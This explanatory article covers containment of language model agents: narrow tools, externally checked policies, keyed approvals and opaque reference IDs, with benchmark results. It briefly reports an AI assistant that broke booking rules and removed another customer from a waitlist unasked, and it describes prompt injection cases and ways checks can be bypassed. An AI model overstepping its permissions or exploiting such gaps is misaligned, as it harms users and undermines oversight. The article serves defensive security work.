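# Containment of language model agents through restricted interfaces and key management

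## What it means to contain a language model agent

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out, for instance by searching a mailbox, editing a file or making a payment. Containment means limiting what such an agent can do, regardless of its instructions or training. A contained agent typically has a few narrow tools and cannot freely read or alter its sensitive data or memory, while trusted software or hardware holds the keys and acts on its behalf. Most of these ideas are older than language models, but they have become a practical concern as companies connect agents to email, source code and payment systems. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption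 of agentic AI services*, 2026).

An ordinary office job shows what there is to limit. A supplier sends a company an invoice, and an agent has to read it and email it to the person who approves payments. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, use this job to explain their own containment design. An agent doing it might touch:

- documents, here an invoice with amounts and bank details;
- memory, such as notes from earlier runs about who approves what;
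- an email service, which can reach anyone with an address;
- a credential, the secret that makes the email service accept a request as the company's own.

The bank details can reach a stranger, a false note in memory can misdirect next month's invoice, and a stolen credential can keep working long after the job ends.

### How an agent acts

The language model only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program gives it a context, which consists of the user's task and whatever the agent has read so far. When the model's output names a tool and supplies arguments for it, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of tool calls. For the invoice, the loop might run three times, to fetch the document, look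 up the approver and send the email. The agent runtime is the model together with the program that runs the loop. The tool interface is the set of named operations, with their permitted arguments, through which the agent can read or change anything.

Many products connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for these messages that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a host application creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the United States National Security Agency, the model writes a structured request, the client turns it into a protocol message, the server matches the message to a tool, and the result returns the same way. A short example message in the Model Context Protocol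 (2026) release notes for July names a tool, "search", and one argument, the query "otters". By then, developers were downloading the project's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

MCP provides a convenient place for a security check but does not supply the check itself. Since July, the tool's name has also appeared in a message header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the message body. The header does not include the call's arguments, so a gateway that reads only the header cannot distinguish an email to the approver from an email to a stranger. In May, the NSA pointed out that authorisation in MCP was optional and that the protocol's own documentation says MCP cannot enforce its security principles. The July revision tightened the rules for credentials, but whoever builds the system still has to decide what each agent may do.

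### Containment and its neighbours

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. The limits include sandboxes (closed-off areas in which programs run), virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic. A simpler containment measure is an email tool that can send only to addresses on a list of approvers, so that text in an invoice cannot make it send to anyone else.

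Unlike containment, training changes what a model tends to do without removing its abilities. It can work well. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, attackers succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%. System prompts and classifiers that screen text also make unwanted actions less likely but not impossible.

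Human approval requires a person to allow an action before the agent can take it. People tire of reviewing requests, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of those they saw. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer who catches nine bad requests in ten and never tires. With no other control in place, a hostile model that kept asking still got a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes. The simulated reviewer is an assumption, but any fixed chance of a miss adds up over enough requests. Approval and containment can also overlap. If software outside the agent refuses to send a payment until a manager clicks to approve it, the agent cannot skip that step. This refusal is containment, but it does not ensure that the manager reads the request before approving it.

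Monitoring records or inspects what the agent does, sometimes only afterwards. It is particularly weak with agents because a manipulated agent often does something it has permission to do. As Anthropic notes, the log then records a successful, authorised call.

Containment protects other things from the running agent, so it is also different from weight security, which protects the model from theft by outsiders. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The two are easy to confuse because encryption and isolated hardware serve both purposes, but a company could guard its weights perfectly and still run an agent that emails invoices to strangers.

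### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. A user may misuse the agent through malice or carelessness. In the invoice case, a clerk might tell it to skip a tiresome check or to send the whole archive to a private address.

The model may also misbehave without being asked to. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but according to Anthropic they are also better at getting around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

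Outside attackers are also a threat. Some attack the runtime's software in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows their instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a prompt injection email that security researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing. Attackers can put such text in an invoice just as easily.

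Containment treats all of these alike because the boundary does not depend on the cause. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt comes from a clerk, a model or an attacker. This also limits what containment can prevent. A clerk who is authorized to email the approver can have the agent send a fake invoice, because the boundary does not distinguish it from a genuine one.

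### Why designers assume the worst about the runtime

Many containment designs treat the runtime as if an attacker already controlled it, even though the agent usually does as its users ask. One reason is that hostile text is hard to tell from useful text. An invoice that says "due Friday" ought to change what the agent does, so a document's influence on the model doesn't prove that the document is hostile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about retrieved documents in general. OpenAI compares spotting a well-made injection to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

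Defences that rely on the model or on a filter have also fared badly against attackers who adapt. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others, who bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally reported attack success near zero. In Aljumaily and colleagues' own tests with two small open models, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, while a check outside the model let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were fixed in advance and the models were modest, so the exact rates will not carry over to stronger systems. For containment, the important result is the gap between what the models proposed and what the surrounding system executed.

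Designs differ in how much they assume an attacker can control. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes that once an attacker's text enters the context, the attacker can dictate the model's output. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow for a cloud-hosted model that cooperates fully with the attacker from the start. Ma and Schmid extend this distrust to the whole runtime, which may invent requests, swap recipients, reuse old approvals or mix up sessions.

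Containment assumes a hostile runtime because a guarantee that holds for a hostile runtime also holds for a confused or well-behaved one, so the designer doesn't have to work out which kind they have. In return, the designer cannot rely on the model's good judgement for anything the guarantee is meant to cover. The assumption is not a forecast of how agents behave. By OpenAI's account, most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI likens the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer sets rules, expects some customers to lie anyway, and uses software to cap the refunds.

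### Who checks the agent, and what they check

An untrusted runtime needs a mediator between it and the email service. A mediator is any trusted component that the agent's requests must pass through, such as a gateway, broker, proxy or executor. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Ma and Schmid place four components there: a gateway for reading, a data store, a policy engine that approves or refuses requests, and an executor that carries them out. They leave out the language model. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that including it would be a mistake because a check that correctly refuses 99% of bad requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can look for.

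Complete mediation means checking every access. Restricting an email tool achieves little if the agent can also send mail from a command line. Least privilege means giving a program only the authority its task needs, which for the invoice is one document and one recipient. Both are among the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975.

In security engineering, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a thing and carries the right to use it in a stated way. This sense of the word is unrelated to a model's abilities. In the system that Odersky and colleagues built, code generated by the agent can write to a file only if it has received a capability for that file, and the programming language gives it no way to forge one.

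Some designs add cryptography. A key is a value, usually a long random number, that controls a cryptographic operation. Encryption uses a key to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption alone does not reliably expose tampering, so programs detect it with a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can recompute the tag, and if even one digit of an invoice has changed, the two tags will not match. Because the same key makes and checks tags, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The private key makes the signature, and the public key, which the owner can share with anyone, can only verify it.

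How well encryption and digital signatures contain an agent depends on who holds the key. An agent with the decryption key can read an encrypted archive, and an agent with the signing key can sign a false invoice. The problem is more direct with online services, because many accept a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it.

### What the agent can read, what it can change, and whose authority it uses

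A design can do well on one of these points and do nothing for the others, so it helps to take them separately.

To route an invoice, an agent needs the vendor, the amount and the due date, but probably not the bank account number. Some disclosure is part of the task, and a fair test has to allow for that. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the real agent with a reference agent. The real agent counts as secure if prompt injection lets an attacker tell apart two values of the user's data only when the attacker could already tell them apart in the reference model. For example, if the task is to tell a supplier the total, the supplier learns the total in both cases, so only additional leaks count against the design.

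Ma and Schmid call an action "effectful" if it can alter something outside the agent or send information to an outside party. The second condition covers actions that look like harmless reading, such as a web search, because the query can disclose private information like an account number.

Their benchmark results show that a defence can control what an agent changes without protecting what it reads. In tests of several defences with the same small model, GPT-4o mini, a defence called Faramesh cut the success rate of attacks on Agent Security Bench from 91.65% to zero. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data, the leak rate with Faramesh was 93.95%, the same as with no defence. Blocking forbidden actions does not protect a secret that the runtime has already read and can pass along through messages or memory. Hiding the secret would still leave the agent able to send the wrong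 document to the wrong person.

Authority is easier to overlook, because the service handling a request receives a valid credential but no information about who prompted the request. OpenAI writes that an agent in its Atlas browser can take many of the same actions as the user, so a successful attack could in principle have an equally broad impact, including forwarding a sensitive email or sending money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a component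 that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority.

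## Narrow tool interfaces and approvals tied to one exact request

A mediator can check a request only if it can tell what the request would do, which depends on the agent's tools. If an agent sends invoices from a command line, each request is a line of text that could do almost anything. A function that emails one invoice to one approver limits the request to two values, the invoice and the approver, which ordinary software can check against a list.

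### What makes an interface narrow

A tool interface can be narrow or wide in several respects:

- its operations, meaning the actions it offers at all, such as reading an invoice, drafting an email or sending one;
- the types of its arguments, since a message number leaves the agent less room than a free-text field;
- the destinations that data or money can reach;
- the rate at which the agent can act, because a company can absorb one mistaken payment more easily than a thousand;
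- the reversibility of each action, since anyone can delete a draft but nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

A shell, the command line of an operating system, is a wide interface in every respect. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes one called mini-swe-agent that reads, searches, edits and executes code with a shell as its only tool. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) calls the shell a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install packages, run programs and build more tools. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can do. The search component of another coding agent, AutoCodeRover, has eight tools, but they can only search, not change files or run commands.

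For a mailbox, a narrow function might be "draft a reply to message N". The agent supplies the message number and the text of the reply. Trusted software looks up who sent message N and addresses the draft to that person, so the agent cannot pick a recipient, and nothing leaves the company until somebody sends the draft. The agent still controls the text, however. An agent under an attacker's influence could include bank details, and if the attacker wrote message N, the draft is already addressed to the attacker. The function does not prevent this, so whoever sends the draft has to catch it.

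Many services don't divide access this finely. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an agent that needs to add one event to a calendar but receives access to the whole calendar, including the power to read and change everything else in it. The paper's system separates reading, writing and creating, so an agent can add an event without being able to delete one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists excessive privileges and weak argument schemas among the typical vulnerabilities of tool-using agents. The drawback of narrow tools is that someone has to foresee which operations the work will need, whereas a shell can also handle unforeseen tasks.

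### Rules that software checks outside the model

Even a narrow function can receive the wrong values, and which values are wrong often depends on the task. Designers therefore add a policy, a set of rules about which requests may go ahead. Three recent systems evaluate such rules in ordinary software outside the model. Here is one rule from each, lightly simplified:

```
Progent:  allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
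FORGE:    Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)
AC4A:     Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to control individual tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. The rule above lets the agent post to the workplace chat service Slack only if the recipient is alice. Rules that forbid calls take precedence over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

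An organisation can write lasting Progent rules by hand, but a language model writes the rules for each task. The model writes the first version from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. After later tool calls, it may propose revisions based on what the agent has read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a weakness, since hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules.

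Progent's safeguard is an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a logical formula holds for all possible values. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when it allows nothing new. Anything else needs approval. In the example that Shi and colleagues use, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list turns out to require reading more emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the revised policy adds tools and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to that one recipient without asking anybody. One of the other emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model falls for it and adds the email tool, the solver flags the addition.

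However, the legitimate addition and the hostile one both arrive in an email, and the solver cannot tell them apart. Someone still has to make that distinction, but less often with the solver. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on banking, travel, chat and office tasks, 6% of policy updates needed approval.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o running both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the rate to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% for the undefended agent. The simulated approver accepted every expansion in these runs, so the results reflect the quality of the model-written rules, not the solver's veto. The initial rules without revisions cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Results also vary with the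 setup. Ma and Schmid adapted Progent's released code to their own AgentDojo tests and measured 3.8%.

A rule about a single call cannot take account of how the agent came to make it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules take the agent's history into account. FORGE began as a policy compiler called PCAS, and its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. The FORGE rule above blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation if untrusted text may have influenced the action and it may carry sensitive data. The rule can therefore allow an email after the agent has read a public document but block the same email after the agent has read a stranger's document and a confidential file.

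To evaluate such a rule, FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing what could have influenced what. Because anything in a model's context might affect its output, FORGE links each output to every message the model was given. Just before an action runs, FORGE waits until the graph is up to date, then traces the links backwards from the action. Unnecessary links make FORGE refuse actions it should allow, and a missing link can hide an attack. Users write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from plain English. The translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to check it. The rules stay fixed during the run.

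*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a competing system, credits PCAS with raising policy compliance from 48% to 93%. Compliance alone is not very informative, because a monitor that blocked everything would comply perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues also measured whether agents finished their work. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service jobs with long rulebooks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. An agent whose booking is refused can correct it before it goes through. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without.

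AC4A controls an agent's access with permissions that each pair a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Permission for a whole year covers every month in it. The application's developer writes a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs, and the user grants permissions through a dashboard. AC4A allows a call only if the user's permissions cover everything the call needs. The same permissions apply when an agent works in a web browser, where AC4A hides forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them.

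Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, but did not run an attack benchmark. In the booking, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or add an event in June. It could not book a flight until the user allowed that particular flight, and even then it could not read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered these requests deliberately, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how well users would choose permissions.

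The AC4A paper describes the translation from calls to permissions as the system's most significant practical limitation, because it takes skill to write and goes out of date. For example, the paper's sample function for a calendar looks for words such as "create" or "edit" in an operation's name and treats everything else as reading, so an operation named "delete" would need only permission to read.

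None of the three systems has a built-in way to limit an agent to, say, five emails an hour. FORGE's users can track timestamps by hand. In AC4A a permission lasts until somebody removes it.

### Why a filter fails when there is another path

Each of these checks works only on requests that pass through it. Restricting an email tool to approvers' addresses does not stop an agent from contacting other people if it can also send messages through a web page. Ma and Schmid add that some tools change the outside world without taking any arguments, so a filter has nothing to inspect.

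Extra paths often result from how the software fits together. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot control tools built into the agent. FORGE intercepts tool calls and common web request libraries, but not a raw network connection that the agent's code opens directly. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap inside the tool, where a check may approve a call's parameters and the tool may then start another program that does more than those parameters suggested.

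Where the check runs also matters. Zou and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agent. FORGE evaluates its rules in a separate service, but the code that pauses each action and waits for the verdict is part of the agent's program, and Palumbo and colleagues count that code as trusted. This is reasonable if the threat is a model that has read a hostile document, but an attacker who has taken over the whole runtime could skip the pause.

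### Tying an approval to one request

Ma and Schmid designed SecureClaw for a runtime that an attacker fully controls. Only one component, the executor, can call the services that act on the outside world, and it runs outside the runtime. The runtime can therefore only ask. For an invoice, the process has five steps:

1. The runtime proposes an action and its inputs, here to email invoice INV_42 to the approver. INV_42 is a reference ID, a label that stands in for the invoice's contents.
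2. The gateway adds what the runtime might lie about, namely who is making the request and in which session, along with details such as the channel and the version of the invoice. The result is the complete request, ρ.
3. The gateway writes ρ in a fixed form, Canon(ρ), so that the same request always produces the same string of characters. From this it computes a short keyed digest, h.
4. The policy engine checks the complete request against its rules. If it approves, it issues an approval that contains h, a time and a single-use action number, and protects the approval with an authentication tag of its own.
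5. The executor receives the request and the approval, computes h again from the request, and compares it with the h in the approval. It also checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused. If everything matches, it fetches the real invoice and sends the email. If anything fails, it does nothing.

The digest is a message authentication code:

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)).

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard way to compute a message authentication code, and k is a secret key that the runtime never holds. Every component that holds k must be trustworthy. The policy engine authenticates its approvals with a different key.

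Suppose the policy engine has approved the email to the approver, and the runtime then replaces the approver's address with a stranger's. The executor computes a digest from the fixed form of the changed request and gets h′. The approval contains h, so the executor does not send the email. The runtime cannot write h′ into the approval without invalidating the approval's tag. It also cannot use the original approval to send the invoice twice, because the executor has recorded the action number, or to send it next week, because the approval will have expired.

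The runtime can still openly request permission to email the stranger. That request restarts the process from the first step, and the policy engine's rules alone determine whether it succeeds.

Security engineers call the weakness that this design addresses a time-of-check to time-of-use gap: a program checks one thing, and something changes before the program acts on it. Ma and Schmid prove a bound on how often an attacker who controls the runtime can exploit it. The attacker wins by getting the executor to accept a request that nobody approved, one that differs from the approved request, or one that it has already carried out. The probability of this satisfies

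Pr[win] ≤ Adv(MAC) + ε(q).

The first term is the attacker's chance of forging an authentication tag. The second is the chance that two different requests, among the q whose digests the system computes, have the same digest. Both are negligible with standard cryptography.

The bound holds only under several engineering assumptions, which are the more likely points of failure in a real deployment. The fixed form must include every detail that can change the effect. If it left out the list of people copied on an email, the runtime could add a stranger to that list without changing h. Including the invoice's version similarly protects against edits to the document after approval. The executor must check and record each action number in one indivisible step that survives a crash, or two simultaneous requests could both get through. There must also be no other way to reach the email service, which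 also requires keeping its credentials away from the runtime.

When an action needs a person's confirmation, SecureClaw also ties that confirmation to the digest, so a manager who confirms one payment has not confirmed a payment of a different amount.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

An executor that does nothing when a check fails is safe, but an agent that stops at every refusal is not much use, so all of these systems return some explanation when they refuse a request. They differ in how much the explanation reveals and in whether a refused request can later be permitted.

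SecureClaw's refusals reveal the least. They come from fixed templates containing a broad category of action, a reason code and a suggestion, such as saving a draft and requesting approval instead of sending. Because the runtime may be hostile, they include no protected data. Ma and Schmid tested the suggestions by switching them off. On a sample of 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, agents completed 43 with the suggestions and 35 without. On 30 tasks modelled on AgentLeak, they completed 20 with the suggestions and 12 without. These samples are small. No attack succeeded in any of the runs, and the suggestions added only about one tool call for every three tasks.

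Progent's default message states which condition the call violated and repeats the user's original task, which may help an agent that has strayed from it. Its rules can also stop the agent or call in the user. FORGE returns a trace of the rules behind the refusal, and Palumbo and colleagues observed agents using such feedback in a drug-safety research system called MALADE. Without FORGE, MALADE's agents queried a United States drug database 40 times without the required approval from a supervising agent. With FORGE, they were refused, asked for approval, and tried again. All 15 runs still reached the right answer, though the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

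Detailed feedback helps an honest agent, but a hostile runtime could use it to learn where the rules are weak. The risk is more serious when a refusal leads the system to grant whatever permission was missing. AC4A offers four responses to a refusal. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests the permission from the user. In "Skip" mode, it looks for a way to do without the permission or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" mode, a language model drafts the missing permission for the user to confirm. In "YOLO" mode, the model drafts and grants the permission, and the agent retries until the action succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO mode provides no security beyond a log.

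*Inside the Scaffold* describes a coding agent with a tool for requesting wider sandbox access mid-session, so the agent can negotiate its permissions. If a person decides each request, they face the same fatigue as in other forms of human approval.

### Permitted, but wrong for the task

Suppose a company has two approvers and its policy allows the agent to send invoices to either. A clerk asks the agent to send an invoice to one of them, the head of purchasing, but text hidden in a document leads the agent to propose the other, who is working with the supplier. The gateway computes a correct digest, the policy engine finds the recipient on its list, and the executor confirms that the request is exactly the one the engine approved. The invoice therefore goes to the wrong person even though every component worked correctly.

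Four of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and none of the four bypassed the executor. In three, the agent took a permitted type of action towards a person or account the attacker had chosen. In the fourth, it made a permitted change to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid explicitly exclude such cases from their guarantee.

The other systems have the same limit. In AC4A, if a user grants permission to change events on a certain day so that the agent can move a meeting, the agent could later use that permission to delete a different meeting on that day. Permissions that expire after one use would help, but someone would have to decide when each should expire. Shi and colleagues mention an attack in which a seller's text persuades a shopping agent to prefer that seller's product over other valid choices. This is even harder to write a rule against, because the purchase is within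 the task, the price may be acceptable, and only the reason for the choice is wrong.

One response is to make the rules more specific. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a FORGE policy for AgentDojo that checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. They compared it with a stricter policy that refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context, and with a simple filter in which a language model picks the permitted tools in advance. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and in every case the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

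| Control | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, request and source rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, strict rule on untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The strict rule stops slightly more attacks than rules that take account of what the user asked for, but the agent completes only about half as many tasks under it. The request-specific rules are clearly better, yet even with no attack they stop the agent from finishing about a quarter of the tasks it otherwise could. The tool filter is much cruder but blocks fewer tasks, so a company might reasonably prefer it for low-stakes work.

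Ma and Schmid suggest making permissions more specific about the person, the object and the stage of the work. For the invoice, that would mean permission to send this document to this approver. But if a clerk says "send it to whoever approves these", the agent has to look the name up, perhaps in its own notes from earlier runs, and a rule based on an altered note would authorise the wrong recipient. A language model can write a specific rule for each request, as Progent's does, but nothing guarantees that the rule matches what the clerk meant. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues leave that step out of FORGE and describe the verified generation of task-specific policies as an open problem.

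## Opaque references in place of sensitive data

A policy on actions does not protect bank details that the runtime has already read. Scanning the agent's answers, messages, memory notes and search queries for the account number can fail because, as Ma and Schmid point out, a hostile runtime can re-encode a secret it has read, and language models are very good at rewording. For example, a filter that looks for ten digits will miss the number written in words.

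Alternatively, a trusted component can hold the account number and give the agent a label for it, so that the number never reaches the runtime. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly recommends removing private data before training or restricting who can use the resulting model, because hiding what a model has already learned conflicts with making it useful.

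### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Operating systems could already stop such a program from reading anything else. The confinement problem is to stop it from passing on the data that the customer gave it. Unlike wrong answers, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

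Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels include any file that the program can write and the program's owner can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce, such as its bill, where the amount charged can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine, which one program can vary and another can measure.

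Agents can leak data through storage, legitimate channels and timing. A note in memory is storage, and an email to an approver is a legitimate channel. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example of a timing leak. A user approves the exact text of a reply, which the agent may send once. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. The monitor blocks this unless the value is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. The messages are the same either way, so only an attacker who can time them learns whether the two texts match.

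Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, but he considered this impractical. His alternative was to let the customer determine the contents of the program's bill and its other visible effects, with trusted software enforcing those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the storage and legitimate channels would add little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Agent designs mostly accept this trade-off, restricting which data enters the confined program and leaving timing outside their guarantees.

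### How a reference ID works

In SecureClaw, a trusted gateway handles every sensitive read. When a tool returns an invoice, the gateway identifies the protected fields, puts their contents in a trusted data store, and gives the runtime a reference ID and a short summary. In Ma and Schmid's example, the runtime sees INV_42 and "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". It can save the ID in memory, pass it to another agent or name it in a request to send the invoice. Only trusted components, such as the executor, can exchange the ID for the invoice.

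For each ID, the data store records the caller who may use it, the session, the expiry time, the version of the document and the destinations it may go to. Unlike a bearer token, a reference ID does not work for a stranger who obtains it, because the record names another caller.

INV_42 is an abbreviation for readability. A real ID is a long, random-looking string, which the gateway can compute as

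ID = HMAC-SHA256(k, nonce ‖ session ‖ object),

where k is a secret key, the nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once, and ‖ means joining the parts together. The contents of the invoice do not appear in the formula, so the ID is not a hash of the secret. If it were, an attacker could hash every plausible account number and look for a match. The ID is not an encrypted copy either, so no key can decrypt it into the invoice. The only way back is a lookup in the store.

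Ma and Schmid prove a confinement theorem for the strictest version of this design, in which the runtime receives IDs and harmless metadata but no summaries. Suppose that an attacker controls the runtime and makes q guesses at IDs it has not received, that N valid IDs exist at any one time, and that each ID has κ random bits. A simulator that knows only the metadata could then reproduce everything the runtime sees, with an error of at most

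min(1, qN / 2^κ) + ε.

The runtime gets essentially no information about the protected values unless it guesses a valid ID. The term ε accounts for the difference between computed IDs and truly random ones, and is negligible with standard cryptography.

The theorem requires IDs of at least 128 bits. At that length, with a million valid IDs and a trillion guesses, the first term of the bound is 10^18 / 2^128, or about 3 × 10^−21. With 32-bit IDs, just a thousand valid IDs and a million guesses would bring the bound to about 0.23. A failed guess must also produce only a generic refusal, because a more helpful error message could guide the next guess.

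Guessing is therefore unlikely to cause a leak, but the theorem also assumes that the gateway recognises every protected field, which is much harder to guarantee. Ma and Schmid tested this assumption on the AgentLeak benchmark by making the gateway miss protected fields at random. When it missed 1% of them, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios, and when it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. Mistakenly protecting up to 20% of harmless fields did little harm, causing no leaks and leaving task success at about 82%.

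The gateway should hide a field when it is unsure whether the field is sensitive. A detector that saw field names and types but not their contents found 99.2% of the protected fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks, and a single miss is enough to expose a secret. A more cautious detector, which also worked from the data's structure, leaked no protected values in any of the 996 scenarios, and agents still succeeded at 85.9% of the tasks.

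### The summary is a deliberate leak

An agent that receives only "INV_42" cannot determine when the invoice is due or who sent it. SecureClaw's summary supplies such facts by declassification, the deliberate release of selected information from a protected value. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep at most eight items from each list and eight fields from each record, and cut each text field after 512 characters. They also replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and start the tokens afresh at every read so that the runtime cannot use them to link documents.

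A second theorem relates what the runtime can learn to what the summaries reveal. Write D(v) for the summary of a value v. Imagine two versions of the data store, which hold the values v₁, v₂, … and v₁′, v₂′, …, and an attacker who tries to tell from inside the runtime which version is real. The attacker's advantage is at most

min(1, Σ Δ(D(vᵢ), D(vᵢ′))) + 2 (min(1, qN / 2^κ) + ε).

The sum runs over all the reads. Δ is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell two summaries apart. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they always differ. The remaining term is twice the guessing bound, because the proof compares two versions of the store. The theorem establishes that the runtime gets almost nothing beyond the summaries, but not that the summaries are safe to release.

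To see how much the summaries reveal, Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of inputs, each pair differing in one sensitive place. The summaries differed for 35 pairs. Swapping one email address, bank account number or web address for another did not change the summary. Changes to a subject line, the first 512 characters of free text, the first eight items of a list, or the name of a payment's sender or recipient always did. In the invoice, the account number therefore stays hidden if it has a recognisable format, but the runtime can read a note in which the supplier mentions being short of cash. For that kind of text Δ is 1, and the theorem provides no confidentiality.

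The task determines what a summary should contain. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a user named Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant also has access to a password reset code from another task. A release policy has to let the assistant send the calendar to a stranger, as Alice intended, but stop it from leaking the code. Someone must write such a policy for every task, which is one reason the paper instead compares the agent with an uninjected reference agent.

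### Variables that the planner cannot read

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, also give the agent labels in place of data, but mainly to keep prompt injections in untrusted text from reaching the model that plans the work. They treat that model as trusted, whereas SecureClaw treats the runtime as untrusted and hides secrets from it. CaMeL and FIDES both build on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

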